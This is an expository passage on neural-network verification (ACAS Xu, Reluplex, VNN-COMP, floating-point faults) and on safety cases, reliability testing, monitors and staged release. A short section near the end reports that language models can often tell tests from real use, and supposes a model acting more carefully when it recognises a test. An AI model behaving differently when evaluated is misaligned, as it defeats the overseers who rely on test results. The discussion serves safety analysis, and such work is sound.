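Each unit either passes its input through or gives zero, so a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that proving even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. Useful verifiers have to rule out most of the cases without checking each one.

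### A collision table compressed into 45 networks

Research on these proofs developed around one example, an early prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. This example is useful here because a neural network replaced something engineers had computed from an explicit model.

ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers modelled how an encounter between two aircraft unfolds, with probabilities for what follows each action. They used dynamic programming, a standard optimisation method, to compute a score for every advisory in every situation, and stored the scores in a table.

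The full table was hundreds of gigabytes. Even after the developers thinned it out to 120 million situations, it needed more than 2 GB, while a table for older certified aircraft computers has to be under about 120 MB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a 2.4 MB network to reproduce the table's scores. When trained with ordinary squared error, the network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories, because the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores. A loss that gave more weight to errors that could change the advice raised this to 90–94%.

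One large network was 50 times slower than a table lookup. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small ones, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values). Only one has to run at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, aircraft had 1.45 near-collisions per 10,000 with the final networks and 1.47 with the table.

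Those simulations measured average performance, but Katz and colleagues wanted guarantees. Their verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables, temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function, and corrects the mismatches one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases, active and inactive, only after correcting it five times. After Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, the bounds on the variables were often tight enough to determine which case applied to each remaining unit.

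They tested ten properties on networks with 300 units each:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (low scores are good) | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved |
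| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
| The advice is consistent in one particular region, for instance "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left (four properties) | 1 each | Proved |

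The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total. The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may keep advising it when the intruder is far away. The developers decided that this was acceptable, which meant the property didn't match what they wanted. The violation for "weak left" was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had also found it, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

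### Collisions that the proofs did not rule out

All of these properties concern a single advisory, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. Suppose a system alternates every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn. It would satisfy the property that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, but the aircraft would fly almost straight into the intruder.

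Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and aircraft together as a closed loop. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within about 150 metres of each other horizontally while at the same altitude.

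Bak and Tran's method rounds the positions, headings and speeds before the network receives them. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run the network on each one. The program started from every possible collision, divided into about 1.27 million groups, and worked backwards second by second to see whether any chain of advisories led to a collision from a safe distance. It usually found one in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such encounters with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided.

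In one of these encounters, a fast intruder approached from behind. The slower aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into it. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180° to +180°. These angles are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. Proving properties of the network over ordinary ranges of angles would not reveal such a fault, because it arises where the network connects to the rest of the system.

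Random simulation finds only some of these collisions. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, in batches of 1.5 million that averaged about 17 collisions each. The aircraft carrying the system never flew faster than 138 metres per second in any of the simulated collisions, but the program found a collision at 269 metres per second by working backwards.

The method can also prove safety. It took 32 minutes to prove that no collision was possible when the system's own aircraft flew at between 305 and 366 metres per second. However, the proof applies to the version with rounded inputs and a check for collisions once a second. An operator who wanted to rely on the proof would have to install the rounding too, and the network would then work much like a lookup table again.

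Bak and Tran analysed the networks, not the original table, so it is unclear how many of the collisions come from compressing the table and how many from the policy it contained. The proofs from 2017 remain valid either way, but they don't show that the aircraft will avoid a collision, which is what matters to a pilot. Proving that also requires a model of how the aircraft moves.

### Limits made of straight lines

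Today's leading verifiers improve on interval arithmetic by keeping track of x. In the two-unit network, let z = x − 0.5, which runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Over that range the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line joining its two ends, which is 0.5x. So

y ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x ≥ 0

and the proof needs no splitting at all. The graph also lies on or above the line z itself, which gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, the exact maximum. A flat line at zero would have been a valid lower line too, but it gives only y ≤ 1, so it pays to search for good slopes. Passing such lines from layer to layer is *linear bound propagation*.

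In a large network, the gaps between the lines and the true graph add up, and the limits may again be too wide to prove the property. The verifier then uses *branch and bound*. It splits the problem, either by dividing the range of an input or by treating the two cases of one unit separately, and computes new limits for each part. It drops the parts where the limits prove the property and splits the rest again. Graphics processors can work on many parts at the same time.

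An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program of this type, α,β-CROWN, came first that year. It won again in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and propagated bounds but never split, solved 1,551. That entry also ran without a graphics processor and attempted fewer kinds of problem, so splitting accounts for only part of the gap.

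The ACAS Xu properties are now routine test problems with a time limit of 116 seconds each, though some of the original runs took days. The ACAS Xu networks have 13,000 parameters each, which makes them among the smaller ones in the competition. The largest is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

That number makes the methods look more powerful than they are. Some of the VGG16 problems let only a single pixel vary, and most of the image problems allow only tiny changes to one picture. The number of parameters matters less than how many units can switch between their two cases within the set D. The competition's vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their developers had to make them shallow and narrow to keep the problems manageable. The 94% is also not a success rate for networks in general, because the people who propose the problems often filter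 out the very easy ones and set time limits to suit.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers. One labels 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, the label was correct and α,β-CROWN could prove that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 would not alter it. Another classifier of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labels 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were both correctly labeled and proven to withstand changes of that size. Across all six classifiers, 5% of the verification attempts reached the 1,000-second time limit.

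### Proofs about numbers that the computer does not use

A verifier is also a program and can have bugs. In 2026 the competition's organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from the winner. They recorded none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which Bak and a colleague had built in two months using an AI coding assistant. Wrong proofs can go unnoticed, though, because for most problems nobody knows the right answer until some verifier produces a counterexample. The competition therefore includes problems with known answers. The organisers would eventually like every verifier to supply a proof that a separate program can check, so that users need not trust the verifier.

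A proof can also be free of mistakes and still fail for the network that people actually run. Most proofs treat the weights and sums as exact real numbers, while computers round. In the usual 64-bit format,

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

when the computer works from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation and rounds to 2⁵³. The order of a long sum depends on the processor, the software and even the number of inputs that the network handles at a time.

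Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid faults in a network that reads handwritten digits by adding a unit whose output depends on rounding, wired so that a change in that output scrambles the answers. One version read 98% of the digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1% in 32-bit. Another worked in all but one of the eight combinations of hardware, software and batch size that they tried. Each of the eight verifiers they tested, including components of α,β-CROWN, missed at least two of the four kinds of hidden fault.

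An attacker designed these networks, and rounding normally changes a network's output very little. For an ordinary network, an engineer might ask for a proof that y ≥ 0.01 instead of y ≥ 0, so that the margin covers the rounding error. This is sensible if somebody has calculated how large that error can be; otherwise the margin is a guess. A verifier can still be wrong about a network that nobody has tampered with when the property it checks is on the border between true and false. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, started from an already trained network and found inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims about it. Katz and colleagues had acknowledged in 2017 that Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic and so could not guarantee soundness.

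The remedy is to prove properties of the rounded computation. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic gives valid limits if the deployed network always adds its numbers in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst one, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Fixed-point arithmetic, which uses a set number of decimal places, is another option because its rounding error has a known limit. The developers of PyRAT, third in both competitions, say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Bak and Tran's method avoids the problem by running the network itself, provided the network runs the same way in the aircraft.

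These conditions are practical for an aircraft computer, where engineers choose one processor and keep it for years. They are much harder to meet in a data centre that spreads its sums over thousands of graphics cores. Learned weather models have already behaved differently on different processors.

### When nobody can write down the right answer

ACAS Xu was an unusually good candidate for proof because it has few inputs, each with a physical meaning, and its designers could say what counts as good advice. For a network that recognises pedestrians, the obvious property to prove is that every image showing a pedestrian gets the label *pedestrian*, but nobody can define that set of images precisely, and a definition that did so would largely remove the need for the network.

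Researchers usually prove *local robustness* instead. They take one photograph with a known label and prove that no small change to its pixels alters the network's answer. This doesn't establish how well the network handles other photographs. For example, one of the competition's traffic-sign networks recognises 96% of German signs but only 82% of Chinese ones, even after its developers removed the types of sign it had never learned. The robustness problems for each traffic-sign network concern small changes to three German photographs, so a complete set of proofs would not reveal that drop.

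Other benchmarks use a second network to generate the images, such as camera views of a car at a given distance, and require a proof that covers every image this network can generate. This makes the set D more realistic, but how well the proof applies to real images depends on how closely the generated ones match them.

Weather forecasting has a similar difficulty. The property that matters is that the forecast matches tomorrow's weather, but the only formula for calculating tomorrow's weather from today's inputs is the simulation that the network replaced. A developer could use the simulation as the specification, but would then be proving that the network copies the simulation's errors.

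People can often write down part of a specification. One example is *monotonicity*, the requirement that the output never falls when a certain input rises. In the two-unit network, y has slope 1 below x = 0.5 and slope 0 above it, which proves that y never falls as x rises. Collins Aerospace gave the competition networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, and its problems include proving monotonicity for some of the measurements. A network that always gives the same estimate would pass, so this property is useful only alongside evidence of accuracy, but it excludes a kind of mistake that a good average score could hide.

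Conservation laws can provide much stronger specifications. Suppose a network predicts the rod's three temperatures from the heating at three points. The specification could be that, for any heating between 0 and 10 at each point, all three heat-balance equations hold to within 0.1. The rule that divides the heating by π² fails because, under even heating of 8, its temperatures make the first equation give 13 instead of 8. If a network is proved to meet the specification, the earlier error bound applies to every heating in that range, so no temperature can differ from the grid solution by more than 0.1/8, or 0.0125. The proof gives this guarantee before the network is used, whereas a residual check covers only a single answer.

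The competition includes a similar but full-sized problem, in which networks predict how electricity should flow through a power grid. One of the properties to prove is that the power at each junction balances the flows along the lines connected to it, within a tolerance. The networks have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters, and the proofs cover small changes around a pattern of demand for which a valid solution exists.

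Learned weather models that advance the forecast six hours in one step have no such equation to check, so a proof could cover only weaker conditions, such as that humidity is never negative. Developers can usually guarantee these conditions more easily with hard constraints.

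## How the reliability of a deployed system is argued

A test score, a residual check and a proof each support a different statement about a learned model. Before an airline or a hospital uses a system containing such a model, somebody has to combine these statements into a reason to believe that the whole system is safe enough. In many dangerous industries that reason is presented as a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

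A safety case starts with a *claim*, such as that a product never overheats. The *argument* breaks the claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and *evidence* such as test results supports each one. Writing out the steps makes it easier to see which ones a learned model weakens.

### From five measurements to every permitted condition

Suppose a manufacturer builds the heated rod into a product and claims that no part of it ever gets hotter than 1.5. The heater can deliver at most 10 at any point. Engineers have measured a real rod under five heating patterns, and they argue as follows:

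1. In all permitted conditions, the heat balance −u″ = f predicts the real temperature to within 0.10. The evidence is the five sets of measurements.
2. The program solves that equation correctly. The evidence is an order-of-accuracy test.
3. The grid error in the run that matters is at most 0.02. The evidence is a second run on a finer grid.
4. Full heating along the whole rod is the worst case, because in this equation extra heat at one point never lowers the temperature anywhere.
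5. Under full heating, the program gives a peak of 1.25.

The real rod should therefore stay below 1.25 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 1.37, which is within the limit.

Five measurements alone would be weak evidence about the infinitely many other heating patterns. The equation connects the measured patterns to the rest, and experiments on thousands of other objects give engineers reason to trust the conservation of heat. Simulation therefore lets a few physical tests support a claim about many conditions. Step 1 is still the weakest step, because the 0.10 comes from only five patterns. The patterns also need different shapes, because engineers cannot distinguish side losses from a higher conductivity using a single shape.

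If a network trained on measurements replaces the program, step 2 establishes almost nothing, since a computer can evaluate the weights correctly and still give a wrong temperature. In step 3, the engineers have no grid to refine. They have a test error, but it is an average over typical patterns, and the argument requires a limit on the error in one extreme case. Step 4 fails unless somebody proves it for the network, because a network's output can fall when its input rises. Without step 4, a single run no longer covers every pattern. The measurements also provide much less evidence about unmeasured patterns, because no law connects them to the patterns that the engineers measured.

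Some of the lost steps can be recovered if the heat balance is known. Engineers can then check the residual of the network's answer under full heating, which makes up for steps 2 and 3, and step 4 holds again because it concerns the equation. If nobody can write an equation for a learned model, engineers can do little except test the system in the conditions of use, so it matters how much testing that takes.

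### How many tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p has to run enough trials to make that chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. In 3/p trials, a system with failure rate p would fail three times on average, so a run with no failures is good evidence that the rate is lower. It takes 299 failure-free trials to support a claim of less than one failure in 100, and about 3 million to support a claim of less than one in a million. If the system fails once, the tester needs about 4.7/p trials instead of 3/p.

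The usual limit for catastrophic failures in civil airliners is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less excessive than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

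In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) start from a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what somebody with no prior opinion should believe. After t₀ hours without a failure, they calculate that the probability of surviving another t hours is

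t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours, a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand and a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. It would need a billion failure-free hours of testing to have a 50% chance of surviving another billion.

Someone who already has good reasons to expect a system to be reliable can reach high confidence with a shorter test, but that confidence then comes mostly from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the required median time to failure is a million hours and the test lasts only a thousand, so the tester has to believe almost from the start that the system meets the requirement.

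Ordinary software has the same problem, and it was the subject of both papers. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good development methods or proofs could fill the gap. A learned model makes the problem worse by removing some of the reasons for prior confidence. The developers of an equation solver can point to established laws and convergence tests, but as Grote and colleagues note, no widely accepted theory explains when deep networks will work well on new data.

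Faster testing helps when a system receives inputs much less often than it can process them. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. A learned weather model is closer to this case than a flight controller is, since it can produce a forecast in minutes. But testers also need a record of the actual weather to check each forecast. A forty-year record covers about 14,600 days. Even if a model had trained on none of those days, passed on all of them, and the days were independent, the record would only support a claim of fewer than one failure in about 4,900 days.

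### Deaths on the road

Human drivers in the United States cause far more than one death per billion hours, so a self-driving car has an easier standard to meet. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculate that driverless cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

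Real fleets will have some deaths, which makes the test longer. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, with 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a test with no injuries would take only about 4 million miles.

A commercial fleet has now driven the distance that looked impractical for test cars in 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports figures for five urban areas that add up to 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At the average American rate of traffic deaths, about three people would have died over that distance.

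The record includes a death. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. That account gives no reason to think the Waymo car was at fault, but the American average counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. Even if it were the only death in the record, the test would need about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) also reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

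The evidence is strong for more common crashes. Waymo counts 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. Waymo compiled those figures itself and raised the human injury rate by 32% to allow for unreported crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

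An average can still hide a problem. Clubic reports that the institute found a 4% higher crash rate for robotaxis than for human drivers in Austin. Phil Koopman (2025) objects to judging these cars by net failure rates alone in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers. He thinks it also matters whether a car drives negligently or shifts risk from one group to another. For example, a fleet could halve total deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths, and many people would not accept that.

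### Starting again after retraining

The 3/p calculation assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test, but developers change their systems, often because a test has revealed a fault. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a repair can undo the earlier evidence because it may introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how bad that fault could be. To be confident that the repaired program is at least as reliable as the old one, a tester would have to run it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

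Repairs improve reliability less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause failures most often appear first. In one command-and-control system, testers increased the running time about twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose by a factor of only 3.6. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. In such systems, a further repair can eventually be as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

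A programmer who repairs ordinary software usually changes a few lines and can often argue that the rest behaves as before. Retraining a network can change every weight, so an engineer can't make the same argument. In a safety case, a cautious engineer would treat the retrained network as a new system and not count the old network's record as evidence of its reliability.

Developers may reply that their training process has worked well every time so far. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how far such a record goes. Starting from no opinion about the process, after n successes in n attempts the probability of another success is

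(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten good retrainings, this formula gives an 11/12 chance that the eleventh is also good and a 1/12 chance that it is bad. Suppose a bad retraining makes the failure rate 100 times higher. The expected rate after the eleventh retraining is 11/12 × 1 + 1/12 × 100, or about nine times the old rate. The formula is crude, and a developer who knows why earlier retrainings succeeded can make a better estimate, but ten successes are not enough to justify applying evidence from hundreds of millions of miles to the newly retrained system.

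A more promising approach is to run the old and new networks on the same inputs. The new one can fail only where the old one also fails or where the two behave differently, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

Measuring disagreement does not require knowing the right answers, and the comparisons can run in parallel on stored data. If 30 million representative inputs produce no important disagreement, the second term is below 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence. Deciding which disagreements are important is difficult, because a retrained network's outputs will nearly always differ slightly from the original's. In a vehicle, a slightly different steering angle also changes the inputs a second later, so stored data can be used to compare only the first step.

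Leaving the network unchanged would preserve the evidence, but conditions change. Grote and colleagues list continuous retraining among the steps typically needed to keep a model robust. A team that seldom retrains risks using an outdated model, but frequent retraining may prevent it from ever collecting enough evidence about any version.

### Several models that fail together

Since no single system can be tested to 10⁻⁹, engineers have often tried to reach it by combining several. Take three separately written programs that vote, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each is wrong in one run out of a million, independently of the others, the chance of a wrong vote is about

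3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

per run. At one run per second, that is roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour, and a tester only has to establish the one in a million. Butler and Finelli show how much depends on the word "independently". Without that assumption, all anyone can conclude from the same test results is that the failure rate lies somewhere between zero and about 1% per hour.

Experiments with ordinary programs went against the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Other researchers found the same.

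Some of these shared failures come from programmers making similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that shared failures would also occur if the versions had nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one in a million that independence would predict.

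Learned models have more in common than those programs did. Developers often train them on the same data with similar network designs, so any condition missing from the data is likely to be hard for all of them. The learned weather models that all forecast record temperatures too close to normal are an example.

Testing can't show that shared failures are rare enough. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year-long test would probably include no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, when the real rate is over 300 times higher. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence in unreliable systems but can never establish it for extremely reliable ones.

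### Restricting where the system works

Many developers respond to the test burden by limiting the conditions in which the system may run, known as its *operational design domain*. A robotaxi might be limited to mapped city streets in good weather. Tests in those conditions are then directly relevant, and the developer doesn't have to make any claim about how the car performs in snow.

Such a limit helps only if it excludes the conditions that cause failures. For the rule that divides the rod's heating by π², the limit has to be on the shape of the heating, but someone who didn't know how the rule worked might limit the heating's strength instead. Developers of a large network often don't know how it works either. They can write limits on speed, rain and daylight, but the network may be sensitive to something nobody has identified.

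The system must also detect when it is about to leave the permitted conditions, and have a safe way to stop. A car can pull over when snow begins, but an aircraft has to keep flying. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. The federal data for Phoenix contained no incidents of that kind, so the company restricted the permitted conditions before a crash forced it to. It could do so because people can recognise and describe a construction site.

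### A monitor and a simpler fallback

Another response is to run the network without depending on it for safety. A separate *monitor* detects danger and switches control to a simpler *fallback*. For the rod, the monitor could be a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and cuts the heater's power at 1.4. The claim that the rod never exceeds 1.5 then depends on the strip and on how far the temperature can rise after the power goes off, not on the network's accuracy.

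Adding a monitor to a network greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose the network produces a dangerous output less than once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses fewer than one dangerous output in 1,000. Establishing the first figure takes 30,000 hours of testing, and the second takes 3,000 staged emergencies. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the system fails dangerously less than once in 10 million hours, which would take 30 million hours to show directly. But they may not be independent, because fog that hides a pedestrian from the network's camera may also hide the pedestrian from a monitor that uses the same camera.

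If the monitor is simple enough, engineers can avoid assuming that failures are independent. They argue instead that it probably contains no fault at all. A faultless monitor catches every dangerous output. In the worst case, a faulty one catches none, and the system fails as often as the network does alone. With a 1% chance that the monitor is faulty and a network rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the expected rate is therefore at most

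0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

This holds even if a faulty monitor would always fail when the network does. But it requires that doubts about the monitor are unconnected with doubts about the network, and that "faultless" includes having the right specification. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood programs, but that no such programs existed yet. They still recommended putting safety functions into separate, simple subsystems, partly because looking for a few dangerous failures is easier than looking for every departure from normal behaviour.

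The monitor must also recognise danger early enough for the fallback to work. In one of the simulated encounters with the ACAS Xu networks, the advice reversed a few seconds before the collision, which would have left a fallback very little time. Some failures give a monitor nothing to detect. A forecast that misses a hurricane can look like an ordinary fair-weather forecast, with plausible winds and pressures throughout. Forecasters can compare it with a physical model's forecast, but if the two disagree, somebody still has to decide which one is wrong.

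### Releasing a system in stages

Developers can also deploy a few copies under supervision and add more as the operating record grows. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, adapted a similar staged process from spacecraft engineering. A model begins in simulated test environments, then has to work on real and representative data, and only later becomes part of a product. Reviewers decide at each level whether it may advance. A system is rated only as ready as its least ready part, so one with an excellent network but unreliable data processing stays at the level of its data processing.

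Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows how fast a release can safely grow. With no other evidence, a company that has had no failures and doubles its total running time in the next stage has an even chance of seeing its first failure during that stage. If it adds only 10%, its chance of getting through the stage without a failure is 1/1.1, or 91%, but it needs about seven such stages to double the total.

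Staged release is meant to ensure that the first failure happens while few copies of a system are running and somebody is watching. It doesn't establish that the system is safe before people are exposed to it. The approach works if the early failures are mild enough to accept and later stages resemble earlier ones. A trial of a hundred cars in Phoenix, for example, won't show how they handle an ice storm. Copies of one network can also fail all at once, since they have the same weights. If an unusual event affects a whole region on one day, a fleet of 10,000 cars could have thousands of failures before anyone can react.

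### What regulators accept

Regulators have known about the test burden for decades and seldom demand direct proof of an extremely low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote a 1992 draft of DO-178, the aviation industry's software standard, whose committee had looked for a trustworthy way to estimate the probability of software errors and found none. The standard therefore requires documented good practice and sets no numerical target. Littlewood and Strigini thought this gave far less assurance than airliners need.

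IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, keeps statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends such testing at its strictest level, while recognising that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not allow a safety analysis to assume that critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. Reactor designers therefore had to provide other protection that did not depend on that software. This is the most realistic of the three policies, because about 30,000 successful tests could support the strongest claim it allows.

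Newer frameworks require more evidence when the stakes are higher. ASME's V&V 40 standard, published in 2018 for simulations of medical devices, starts with the question the simulation is meant to answer. It then assesses *model risk* from how much the decision depends on the simulation and how serious a wrong decision would be. A simulation that only helps an engineer choose which prototype to test needs less evidence than one that replaces a trial on patients. The evidence consists largely of code verification, solution verification and comparison with measurements.

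In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance that applies much the same idea of risk to AI used in decisions about drugs. One of its examples is a model that predicts which patients could have a life-threatening reaction, so that the others can go home without close monitoring. The risk is high because the decision depends on the model alone and a mistake could be fatal. In another example, a model checks how full a drug's vials are, but the manufacturer also tests vials before release, which lowers the risk. Under the guidance, the developer proposes a plan for showing that the model is credible, carries it out and reports any departures from it.

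The two frameworks differ most in the evidence that follows the risk assessment. In its draft, the FDA asks not for convergence tests but for the source and quality of the training data, the model's performance on independent test data, and the developer's plan for maintaining that performance after deployment. These are reasonable requests, but the resulting evidence cannot support claims about cases unlike the test data, as the heat balance did for the rod beyond the five measurements.

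Proposals in aviation are meant to make that restriction explicit. In a 2024 concept paper on systems that assist or work with people, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the operational design domain, show that their data cover it, and verify both the trained model and the software that runs it. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation industry standards, have been working since 2019 on a joint process for developing such systems. These proposals give an inspector more to examine than a single test score, but they still rely on the developer's description of the conditions, with the same risk that it leaves out something the network is sensitive to.

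### Systems without a full specification

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, lack a full specification, which the arguments so far have relied on. An engineer can define when a rod is too hot, but nobody can list every harmful thing a model might do for millions of users with different requests. A developer can instead test a narrower claim, such as that a model cannot help with a certain kind of attack, but the safety case then covers only that danger. Feakins and colleagues describe the debate about safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models as nascent.

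The argument also assumes that a system behaves in a test as it does in use. Even a machine without intelligence can violate this assumption. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce their emissions mainly while it lasted, so passing many laboratory tests showed little about emissions on the road. A language model can recognise a test without anyone deliberately programming it to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

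That experiment measured only whether a model can tell tests from real use, not whether it behaves differently in them. But the 3/p rule needs test cases that are a fair sample of use. If a model acts more carefully whenever it recognises a test, 3 million passes support a failure rate below one in a million only for cases it identifies as tests. More tests of the same kind would not help. Testers would have to make tests that the model cannot distinguish from use, or monitor it during real use.

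## Testing a system in a simulator that was itself learned

A company that needs evidence from hundreds of millions of miles of driving can simulate most of them. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads without a human driver, and billions of miles in simulation. Nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash, and engineers can replay it as often as they like. But simulated miles are evidence about safety only if simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. Some developers now generate the streets, objects and other road users with a *learned simulator*, also called a world model, which is a neural network trained on recordings. These developers are using one learned model to check another, so they need to check the simulator too.

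### A policy and a simulator taking turns

The program that turns a robot's or car's sensor readings into movements is called a *policy*. If oₜ stands for the sensor readings at time t and aₜ for the action, the test is a loop:

aₜ = π(oₜ)
oₜ₊₁ = M(oₜ, aₜ)

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy π chooses an action, the simulator M generates the camera images that should follow, and the policy reacts to those images. A learned weather model works in much the same way, except that no policy chooses actions.

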